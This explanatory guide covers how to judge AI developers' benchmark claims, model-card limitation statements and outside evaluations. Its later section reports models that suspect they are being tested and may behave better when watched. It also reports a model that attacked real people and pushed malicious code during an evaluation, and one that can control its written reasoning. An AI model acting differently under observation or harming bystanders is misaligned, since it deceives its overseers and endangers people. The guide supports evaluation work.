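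The results tables for GPT-4.1 include only OpenAI's own models, which avoids mismatched comparisons with rivals. The tables can help a customer decide whether to upgrade, but they can't support the announcement's claim that GPT-4.1 is "a leading model for coding".

For each rival model in a table, the reader needs the exact version, the date and source of its score, and the effort level and harness used. The comparison should also include the score of any newer model the rival's developer has since released, and any higher score the developer has published for the same model. Developers' scores for their own models are usually a reasonable source, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI found that most self-reported results on GPQA were close to its own.

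## Whether the tests match the claim

A developer can report a score accurately, under the same conditions as its rivals, and the score can still be a poor guide to the job a customer has in mind. To judge whether a test is relevant, start from the claim or the intended use and work towards the benchmark table:

1. Write down the use in one specific sentence. "Good at customer service" is too vague to check, but "answers refund requests by email and pays up to £100 without approval" is specific enough.
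2. List the abilities it needs. The model has to understand a muddled message, apply the shop's policy, work out the right amount and recognise cases that a person should handle.
3. For each ability, look for a reported test that measures it directly. If there is none, look for a test whose scores tend to rise and fall with that ability. Simulated customer conversations test the use of a refund policy directly, while a mathematics benchmark is only indirect evidence that the model will calculate refunds correctly.
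4. Write down the abilities that nobody tested. This list is easy to forget, because a card has no row for a test that nobody ran.

These steps adapt advice for people who choose tests. In January 2026, NIST released a draft called NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to set objectives, select benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and the news list of NIST's AI centre showed no final version in early December. In July, government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that builds on the draft.

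The Network asks evaluators to document whether a benchmark measures an ability directly, is conceptually related to it, or predicts an outcome they care about. For a direct test, they should check that it covers the range of relevant tasks and resembles the real use in format. A multiple-choice law exam has the wrong format for a firm that wants a model to draft contracts, even if every question is about contracts. For a conceptually related test, they should look for evidence of the relationship in actual uses and in the judgement of subject experts. For a predictive test, they need data on what happened once people were using the models.

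*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes convergent validity, which means that a test agrees with other tests of the same ability, from predictive validity, which means that it predicts later outcomes. Agreement between benchmarks is evidence of convergent validity but doesn't establish predictive validity. In the paper's example, models that solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems may also do well on other reasoning tests, but that doesn't show that they will reason better at work.

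Even when test scores correlate with performance on the job, the higher-scoring model may be worse at it. With a correlation of 0.5, the higher-scoring of two models is better at the job only two times in three, by the same conversion as for pairs of benchmarks.

The Network's guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of agents, of how likely a model is to misbehave, and of how much a model helps people. A shop that lets a model issue refunds unsupervised needs evidence of how the model behaves as an agent, so a card could follow this guidance perfectly and still be inadequate for the shop.

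### Abilities that many benchmarks leave out

A developer can report a dozen tests in one area that all miss an important part of the work. For *SLR-Eval*, Hamblin, Song and colleagues (2026) read the announcements, model cards and system cards for 39 releases of flagship and mid-tier models by six developers between October 2025 and October 2026. They found 26 public coding benchmarks, counting versions of the same test as one. Terminal-Bench appeared in 34 of the releases and SWE-bench Pro in 20, and all six developers reported both at least once.

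Twenty-four of the 26 benchmarks fix the required behaviour in advance. The model receives an issue, a task description or a reference program, and the grader checks whether the model's code behaves as required. The exceptions are SWE-Atlas Codebase QnA, which consists of questions about existing code, and CursorBench, which includes some code review. No benchmark's public documentation describes a task where the model must decide whether the requested behaviour is sound.

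An example from Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across a cluster of computers, shows why this matters. Some programs can run only when all their parts have started. If two such programs each need four graphics chips and the cluster has only four, each program may get two, and neither can start. Expert reviewers noticed that a proposed fix still assigned the chips one at a time, so the same deadlock could occur. A typical coding benchmark would give the model this flawed design and reward the model for implementing it faithfully.

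The omission is partly deliberate. SWE-bench Verified leaves out tasks with unclear descriptions because a grader can't fairly mark the answer to an ambiguous question. But programmers regularly deal with unclear requests. The Network warns that automating the grading pushes evaluators towards testing abilities that a machine can easily score.

Hamblin and colleagues built a benchmark to fill the gap, using 58 real design proposals and the problems reviewers found in them. The best of 23 agents, Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, scored 0.447 out of 1. By September 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97%, so a near-perfect coding score doesn't guarantee skill at judging designs. The 0.447 is less useful for comparing models with a human expert, because a score of 1 would require finding everything a whole group of reviewers found, on average 15 people in a discussion of 94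 comments. The grader also gives no credit for valid objections the group missed. The survey excluded developers' internal benchmarks, so some companies may already test this ability privately.

Reliability is missing from tests in many subjects, not only coding. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers urged NIST to make it an objective of evaluation alongside accuracy. They divide reliability into four parts:

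- consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with rephrased instructions and technical faults
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how much harm its failures do.

The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily from one model to the next, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only marginally. They call the findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks, and newer models may have broken the pattern. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that a more accurate model is also more reliable.

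Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equal. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the most common violation across all the models was financial, such as charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers found this by using a language model to check full transcripts, since the final scores don't distinguish a wrong refund from a harmless failure.

How much reliability a buyer needs depends on supervision. An agent that gets 90% of refund requests right may be acceptable if an employee approves each refund, but probably not if the shop pays them automatically.

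Discrimination can go untested even when a card has results for bias. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups asked NIST to add two kinds of test for high-stakes uses. A test for disparate treatment checks whether a model answers identical requests differently depending on the person's race or another protected trait. A test for disparate impact checks whether results are worse for one group even if the model applies the same rule to everyone. A model that recommended homes by income alone could pass the test for disparate treatment and still direct most buyers of one race to areas with poor schools.

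The alliance had used the NIST draft to check for racial bias and steering in several models that recommended homes to buyers. It concluded that the most consequential decisions came at the start, when evaluators chose what to measure. Anthropic's July and September cards include the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers short questions. Such stereotyping is related to steering, but an estate agent would need a test that uses actual housing requests.

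By reading the raw data, NFHA staff also found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. The letter has no figures for how often this happened. This finding is a good reason to read a sample of answers, but it doesn't show how far to distrust automated scores in general.

### Whether higher scores lead to more finished work

Developers often present coding benchmarks as evidence that a new model will help programmers get more done. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tested this claim with a natural experiment. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export-control directive cut off every customer, and access returned on 1 July. Most Fable 5 users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

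Hua used public pull requests on GitHub to follow 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it adds the change. The main measure was the share of pull requests merged within seven days. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and, as far as their pull requests showed, never used Fable 5.

The analysis compares how the merge rate changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Anything that affects both groups equally on the same day, such as a public holiday, cancels out. The method assumes the two groups' merge rates would have changed in the same way without the suspension.

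Hua also studied model upgrades, comparing the same developers in the week before and the week after they switched. In the six upgrades where both models had SWE-bench Pro scores, the new model scored 5 to 18 points higher.

| Outcome | Change with the higher-scoring model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days, with access to Fable 5 | +1.4 points | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Merged within seven days, after five upgrades | −0.9 points | −1.9 to +0.2 |
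| Merged pull requests per week, after six upgrades | +2.4% | −4.9% to +10.2% |
| Pull requests with a failed automated check, after five upgrades | +0.3 points | −1.4 to +2.0 |

None of the changes is statistically significant. Hua's main explanation is that programmers mostly give a model work that the older version could already do, so they don't use the extra ability a benchmark measures. In an Anthropic survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, more than half said they could fully hand over only 0 to 20% of their work. Developers in Hua's study also didn't seem to give new models harder tasks, judging by the length of their descriptions, the number of files they mentioned and the share of new features.

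Hua also suspects that the benchmarks represent real work poorly. SWE-bench Pro counts a task as solved if the code passes the tests from the original fix. It doesn't measure whether a model can interpret a vague request or revise its code after a review. Hamblin and colleagues identified much the same gap from the benchmarks' documentation.

The study's biggest weakness is that the merge rate had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already merged 92.7% of their pull requests within a week, which left 7.3 points to gain. They also used Fable 5 for only part of their work: 82.3% of their pull requests named it in the first three days, but only 26.9% after it returned. Adjusting for this partial use, Hua estimates that Fable 5 raised the merge rate of pull requests that used it by 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. The upper end is above the 7.3 points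 available, so the suspension alone can't rule out that Fable 5 led to the merging of nearly every pull request that would otherwise not have merged within a week.

The five upgrades are more informative about the size of any gain. The merge rate could have risen by about 5 points, but the interval's upper end is +0.2. Developers chose when to switch, though, which makes the cause harder to establish, and a quality problem in Anthropic's coding tool may have lowered the merge rate after one of the upgrades. Hua also checked the share of pull requests merged within an hour, which started at about 75% and so had more room to rise, and found no significant change there either.

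A merge is also a limited measure of productivity. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own author, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows that a developer considered the work finished, but not that the code was good or took less time to write. Hua cites an experiment with assigned tasks in which each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, a gain that the merge rate would not show.

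The study's data therefore don't fully support its title. The interval includes a 10% rise in merged pull requests per week, which many companies would pay for. The results do show that an 11-point lead on SWE-bench Pro doesn't guarantee programmers a visible gain on ordinary tasks. A team whose current model already completes most of its assigned tasks would learn more by trying the new model on work the team still does by hand.

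### Faulty tasks in relevant tests

A benchmark on the right subject can still mislead if many of its tasks are faulty. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks came from the release documents of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and others came from papers accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025.

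The agent looked for problems in the instructions, the software environment and the grading. It classed a problem as major if it made the task unsolvable, and as minor if someone with enough expertise could get around it. In one example of faulty instructions, the instructions are only to sort some records, but the test accepts only one order, which depends on a field the instructions never mention.

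| Subject | Benchmarks | Tasks with a major problem | Tasks with only minor problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medicine | 17 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 8 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 15 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Images and other media | 37 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Retrieving information | 8 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
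| Coding | 24 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| All subjects | 168 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

Major problems are nearly three times as common in tests of medicine and professional work, the subjects that matter most to hospitals and law firms, as in tests of coding and mathematics. Less can go wrong with mathematics tasks because they usually have a numerical answer and need no special software.

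The agent made mistakes too. When people reviewed 56 of the major problems it reported, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the same held for all 168 benchmarks, the share of tasks with a major problem would fall from 25.7% to between 19% and 23%. But the sample came from only 12 leading benchmarks, and the agent may be less accurate on medical questions. The agent also misses problems. On Terminal-Bench 2, a version that could read records of models' attempts found 14 of the 21 problems that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently, so the true share of faulty tasks could be higher than 25.7%.

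Removing the flagged tasks raised models' average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Some increase is expected, since models tend to fail tasks that can't be solved. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of the models also changed, so the faults matter to a buyer who is comparing them.

Readers can look up a benchmark in the published audit, or follow the Network's advice and inspect some tasks themselves. A small sample is enough to detect a serious problem. If a quarter of the tasks are faulty, a random sample of ten will include at least one faulty task 94% of the time. The person inspecting the tasks has to know the subject, because a wrong drug dose looks as plausible to a layperson as a right one.

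### A hospital reads a system card

Suppose a hospital wants GPT-6 Astra to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines have changed. A hospital doctor will check every draft. HealthBench and the test of indirect prompt injection, both in OpenAI's card, are clearly relevant. HealthBench scores a model's replies in conversations about health against criteria written by doctors.

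| What the job needs | Evidence from the two tests |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | HealthBench is related, but it uses conversations instead of hospital records |
| Finding every change of medicine in a long record | Neither test measures this |
| Ignoring instructions hidden in a scanned letter | Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, which is direct evidence if the attacks resemble those the hospital might face |
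| Equal quality for all groups of patients | Neither test measures this |
| Saving doctors' time | Neither test measures this |

The hospital should use the corrected HealthBench scores and check that the card describes the version it would buy. It should also search the rest of the card for the three abilities that these tests don't measure. The 41.5% rate of major problems is an average across 17 medical benchmarks and may not apply to HealthBench, so one of the hospital's doctors should read some of HealthBench's conversations and scoring criteria.

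A high HealthBench score would be a good reason to put Astra on a shortlist, but it would not show how often Astra leaves a medicine out of a summary, which is probably the most dangerous mistake for this use. The hospital can measure this by having Astra summarise past cases and asking doctors to compare the drafts with the records. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), the announcement of another draft, notes that requirements and evaluation methods can vary significantly between fields.

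If the doctors find no missing medicine in 300 randomly chosen cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test is much less informative about small groups. If 30 of the 300 patients had needed an interpreter, finding no errors among them would rule out only error rates above about 10%. To test for unequal quality, as the civil rights groups recommend, the hospital would have to include more of those patients. Running some of the records through Astra several times would also show whether it makes the same omissions each time.

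These checks measure the drafts, but the hospital also wants to know whether doctors work faster and still catch the mistakes. To find out, it has to compare doctors who use Astra with doctors who don't, which is called an uplift study. NIST is taking comments on a draft about such studies until 22 February 2027. The hospital's results would apply only to supervised use. If Astra left out a medicine in 2% of drafts and doctors caught 80% of those omissions, 4 summaries in 1,000 would go out with a medicine missing. Without the doctors' check, 20 in 1,000 would.

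## What a limitation statement has to say

The hospital had to work out for itself which parts of the job the two tests didn't measure. A developer can save buyers much of that work with a limitation disclosure that includes the evaluation it applies to, the direction and likely size of the error, and a conclusion readers should no longer draw.

Anthropic's remark that "Output quality varies by language" gives none of these. An informative version, with invented figures, might read:

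> On GMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, the model answered 91% of 400 questions correctly in English and 78% in Yoruba. The English score overstates its performance in Yoruba by about 13 points, with a margin of error of about 5. We did not test conversations or long documents in Yoruba. The other results in this card all come from tests in English and may not apply to Yoruba speakers.

The size of a limitation is usually the hardest part to supply. A developer that can't estimate it can give a range or write that it is unknown, and either is better than writing only that a problem "may" occur. A warning that applies equally to any competing model, such as "the model can make mistakes", doesn't help anyone choose a model or decide how to use it.

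### Which way each limitation pushes the conclusion

The same flaw can have opposite effects on two claims. In the table, "too strong" means the results make a claim look better supported than it is.

| Limitation | Claim: the model can do this job | Claim: the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Known failure | Too strong for tasks of that kind | Too strong if the failure does harm |
| Untested area | Unsupported | Unsupported |
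| Weak elicitation | Too weak | Too strong |
| Contamination | Too strong | Too weak, in tests of dangerous skills |
| Suspicion of a test | Too weak, if the model holds back | Usually too strong |
| Small sample | Wrong in either direction | Wrong in either direction, and often too strong if testers found no problem |
| Details withheld | Hard to judge | Hard to judge |

Anthropic described a known failure well in its November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main passages. Teams used the model to write biology research plans, and graders have yet to give any plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model is very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but a poor judge of novelty and of which technical details matter. A laboratory can act on that by using the model to review literature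 and letting its scientists choose the project.

A limitation statement is also more useful if it says who the limitation affects most. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observes that people who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Results from expert users therefore probably overstate how well beginners would do with the model.

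When an area hasn't been tested, readers tend to assume the nearest available score applies to it. Canada's industry department, ISED, warns in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that a test with one try per question doesn't cover people who ask the same thing in hundreds of ways to get a forbidden answer. If a safeguard fails on 1% of requests, a one-try test gives it a score of 99%, but someone who makes 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of getting through.

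When elicitation is weak, a score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. The biology teams that used Mythos 5.2 reported "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools rather than the model. With better software, the same teams might have produced better plans, so their results are stronger evidence of what the model can do than of what it can't.

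Contamination usually raises scores, and a developer can estimate by how much if some questions have stayed private. If a model scores 90% on the public questions and 80% on private ones of equal difficulty, contamination has probably added about 10 points to the public score. ISED recommends holding back part of each test for this purpose. It adds that only a large private share reduces the risk substantially, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar training data.

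Small samples are common in tests that rely on experts. Two chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. With so few ratings, nobody can tell whether the model is inconsistent or the third expert used it differently.

In another exercise, five teams used the model to plan a defence against a crop disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others. Anthropic and its partner, Frontier Design Group, concluded that generalists with the model largely overcome the gap in expertise "in this scenario". Five teams are too few to show whether this is true, because even if both specialist teams had outscored all three others, that ranking would occur by chance one time in ten.

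A developer can also use sampling error to play down a decline. In its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes the model's election integrity results as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 "but within the margin of error". The results are compatible with no decline, but also with a decline about twice the measured one. A reader needs the difference and the margin to know whether the larger decline would matter.

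### Three statements from recent cards

One of the better disclosures in the Mythos 5.1 card is about a test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past screening at gene-synthesis companies. The model met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic writes that it increasingly doubts whether the results meaningfully indicate biological viability. The automatic grader may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work.

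In this disclosure, Anthropic names the evaluation, explains how the error can go in either direction, and warns readers that a pass doesn't mean the design works. The only thing missing is the size of the error, which Anthropic could have estimated by asking experts to check a sample of the grader's decisions. Anthropic also says it will drop the test from future cards, so a reader who later finds no result for it will know why.

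A second statement from the same card is less useful. Anthropic used a version without safety training in many of its biology tests to avoid refusals, but that version would still sometimes "refuse or underperform on a small fraction" of the tasks. Anthropic believes this "does not significantly impact the conclusions".

Refusals lower the score, so the direction of their effect is clear. The size of the effect is vague, though it would have been easy to bound. For example, if a model solved 50 of 100 tasks and refused 3, its score without refusals would be between 50% and 53%.

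Whether such an error matters depends on the conclusion. Anthropic already assumes that Mythos 5.1 can help people with basic training make known weapons, so somewhat higher scores would not change that conclusion. But it also concluded that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. That conclusion relies partly on exercises in which participants generally used the version without safety training, so an underestimate could matter. Anthropic writes that some of the model's errors of judgement may be more pronounced in that version. Two automated tests relevant to new weapons, which Anthropic ran on the final model, provide some reassurance.

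The third statement is about Mythos 5.2 noticing that it is being tested. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, on transcripts from its automated behavioural audit. A second model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice. Transcripts from Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more 43% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

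These figures show how common the awareness is but not how it affects the model's behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of that effect. Recognising a test might have made the model behave better in those transcripts, or it might have led the model to choose a different but equally harmless action. The objection is fair, because Anthropic acknowledges that awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but without an estimate readers can't work out how much to lower their own.

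### Models that suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In 96% of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, also gives this figure.

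Someone who drives carefully with an examiner in the car may drive differently alone. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 2% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will measure a rate of

0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 2% = 0.18%.

In an invented example, a model shows the tested behavior 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 2% of the time when it doesn't. If customers' requests arouse suspicion only 10% of the time, the rate in use will be 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 2% = 1.81%, about ten times higher than in the test. If the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, its suspicion doesn't make the test result less accurate.

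Testers also have much less evidence than the number of cases suggests. A clean result in 1,000 cases would normally rule out, with 95% confidence, a misbehaviour rate above 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't. A clean result in those 40 rules out only rates above about 7%, and they may be unusual, for instance because they involved simpler tasks.

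The 96% and Anthropic's 43% don't conflict, because they measure different things in different tests. A model can consider that it might be in a test, dismiss the idea and carry on as usual. But a count based on written reasoning can be too low. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

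A model can also behave worse when it suspects that a situation isn't real. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results. The researchers therefore advise against dismissing bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real.

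A bad result remains important evidence even if the model suspected a test, because the model may make the same mistake in real use. Suspicion weakens a good result more, because it may be the reason the model behaved well. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why newer models behaved better. Customers will get the improvement too if it comes from better training, but they may not if it comes from greater awareness of the test.

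Developers do disclose evaluation awareness as a problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe", which at least gives the direction of the possible error. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has a section on metagaming, in which a model reasons about the test or its graders instead of the task. To estimate the effect, a developer can run the same scenarios with and without obvious signs of a test, or suppress the internal signals linked to awareness, and see whether the behaviour changes. An informative disclosure would then give the result, for example that misbehaviour rose from 1% to 3% when the model was less suspicious.

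### The STREAM standard

For a long time, the more basic problem was that many limitation sections were empty. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Authors usually described how they had trained a model, but the sections on limitations and evaluation were among those most often left blank. The leading developers now publish far longer documents and usually fill in these sections, so readers have to check for missing details instead.

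McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist of such details for benchmarks that measure chemical and biological risks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups.

**Relevance to a threat** has three criteria. Developers should explain which ability the test measures and which threat it informs, including the type of attacker. They should state which scores would show that the model has or lacks a worrying ability, and whether they set these scores before running the test. They should also include one sample question with an answer, blacking out dangerous details if necessary, and say whether the question is typical.

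STREAM gives an example in which a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science students, would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems, while a higher score would be only minor evidence for it. A result on one side of a threshold can therefore be much stronger evidence than a result on the other.

**Test construction and grading** has nine criteria, some of which depend on the grading method. Three apply to every test: the number of questions (and how the developer chose them, if it used only some), the format and scoring method, and how the developer wrote and checked the grading criteria. If people graded the answers, the report should describe who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If a model did the grading, the report should identify the model and any changes to it, describe the procedure, and state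 whether the developer compared its grades with those of people or other automatic graders.

The three criteria on elicitation cover the exact version of the model, the active safeguards and any adaptations to get round them, and the techniques used to get the best performance. A low score means something different if the version tested refused half the questions than if it refused none.

Three more items concern the model's results. Developers should report representative figures such as the mean and maximum, the uncertainty along with the number of runs, and the results under other conditions, such as without search tools.

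Five criteria cover comparisons with human performance. If people took the test, readers need to know who they were and how the developer recruited them; how they scored and how their test differed from the model's; and what the developer did to get their best performance. If nobody took it, the developer should explain why a human comparison would be unsuitable or impractical, and offer another point of comparison.

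The last five apply to the report as a whole. Developers should explain how the evidence supports their overall conclusion and describe what results would have overturned it, noting whether they registered those conditions in advance. They should also predict how models will perform in the near future, disclose how much time staff had to interpret the results before release, and describe any notable disagreements. Time matters because a team with two days to study its results is more likely to miss an error than one with two weeks.

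Each criterion is worth 1 point if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it satisfies only the minimum, and 0 otherwise. Only information in the report itself counts. Anthropic loses credit under this rule when it refers readers of the Mythos 5.1 card to earlier cards for detailed descriptions of its biology tests. The rule is strict, but it saves readers from searching through several long documents.

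McCaslin and colleagues point out that a developer can meet the standard and get a high score with badly flawed evaluations, as long as it reports enough for outsiders to find the flaws. They also warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

### How three reports scored

Three of STREAM's creators later applied it to reports from spring 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) covers OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two researchers scored the reporting separately, and then all three met to resolve disagreements. For lack of time, only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report. The researchers sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them.

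Because some criteria are alternatives, the researchers counted 23 in total. Eight of these were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and another eight were met only in part. No report met the other seven.

Individual tests did much worse than this combined figure suggests. The best-reported test in each document met the following number of criteria at least in part:

| Report | Criteria met, best-reported test | Share |
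|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The most notable things all the reports left out were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and what results would have overturned their conclusions. Anthropic, for example, reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but didn't print any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan.

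Reed and colleagues also show how an omission can change the conclusion. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts had answered a harder version of one test, so that comparison favors the model.

OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, in a format with one correct answer per question. This suggested that o3 was no more capable than o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden an increase in a potentially dangerous skill. OpenAI couldn't have followed the recommendation, because SecureBio published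 it after the o3 report came out. But OpenAI could have warned that the easier format might be hiding a difference, as it clearly did for another biology test that it had changed.

The scores describe only three documents, all older than the standard. The researchers chose them because they were among the most detailed available, so other companies' reports at the time were probably worse. The researchers also acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores, and that reports seem to be getting more detailed.

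The September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 gives a notable score for each automated test on known weapons. For the Virology Capabilities Test, that score is the experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. But the most important omission of 2025 still draws complaints. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of its threshold for new biological weapons, but asked what higher number would have crossed it. Anthropic could answer without committing to a rigid rule, because Reed and colleagues ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk. For example, it might write that two plans scoring 6 or more for feasibility would have led it to reconsider.

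### Withholding details for security

A set of questions and correct answers about making weapons is dangerous in itself, and a full account of successful jailbreaks would give attackers instructions. Publishing test questions also makes contamination more likely. ISED favours as much openness as possible but accepts all three risks as reasons to withhold details. It suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developers who have to fix the problem.

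Developers can still share details that are too sensitive to publish with an independent party. STREAM gives a developer full credit for a withheld item if the report confirms that an outside body, such as a government institute, has seen it, and the report includes a statement from that body. Readers then don't have to rely on the developer's word alone, and the details are kept from attackers.

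SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a good example because it describes a gap in the model's safeguards without showing the public any of the dangerous requests. OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the model with different safeguards, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. An early variant with its external filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. All the variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the gap was in one layer of protection.

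Outside reviews have limits too. SecureBio received access on 26 October and the updated variants on 6 November, and delivered its final report on 13 November, so it had a week to review the versions closest to launch. Reviewers may also depend on developers for access or income, and ISED asks all evaluators to disclose such relationships. Readers cannot judge these limits from a statement like "We shared the results with external experts." A useful statement from a reviewer includes what the reviewer saw, how much time they had, whether the developer could edit their findings, and whether the withheld details would change a reader's conclusion.

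Security is also a poor reason to withhold many of the details on STREAM's list. An attacker gains nothing from learning how many questions a test had, how often the graders agreed or how many times the developer ran it.

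## Checking a summary against outside results

When a developer's report omits a detail, or a score looks surprisingly high, a reader can check whether anyone else has run the same test. The reader can note the exact model version, benchmark version, metric and effort setting from the developer's table, then look for matching results on the benchmark's own leaderboard, from organisations that run tests themselves, such as Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, and in reports by outside evaluators such as METR.

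A score that appears in two places may come from a single run, because many sites republish other people's scores, as Epoch AI does on its Terminal-Bench page. Knowing who ran the model helps a reader judge whether the second source confirms the first.

A genuine rerun is good evidence that a score is right, but it doesn't show that the test suits the reader's purpose. For a broad claim such as "good at coding", a coding test that the developer didn't choose is more informative. If the model leads only on the benchmarks in its launch table, its lead will probably shrink on such a test.

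### How Evaluation Cards works

Searching by hand is slow because results are scattered across leaderboards, papers and company websites. In June 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a research community, presented a website that gathers them in one place. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

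The scores and any available settings come from a shared database called Every Eval Ever. A second project, Auto-BenchmarkCards, uses a language model to write a description of each benchmark from its paper and web pages. Public catalogues supply facts about the models, such as release dates and sizes. Software then matches different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", so results for one model appear together.

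The site files each score under up to five levels:

1. **Family:** a group of related benchmarks, such as the various versions of MMLU.
2. **Composite:** a collection that someone publishes under one name, such as the Artificial Analysis index. Some benchmarks don't belong to one.
3. **Benchmark:** a single test with its own questions and scoring method.
4. **Split:** a part of the benchmark, such as its algebra questions.
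5. **Metric:** the scoring rule, such as accuracy or pass@1.

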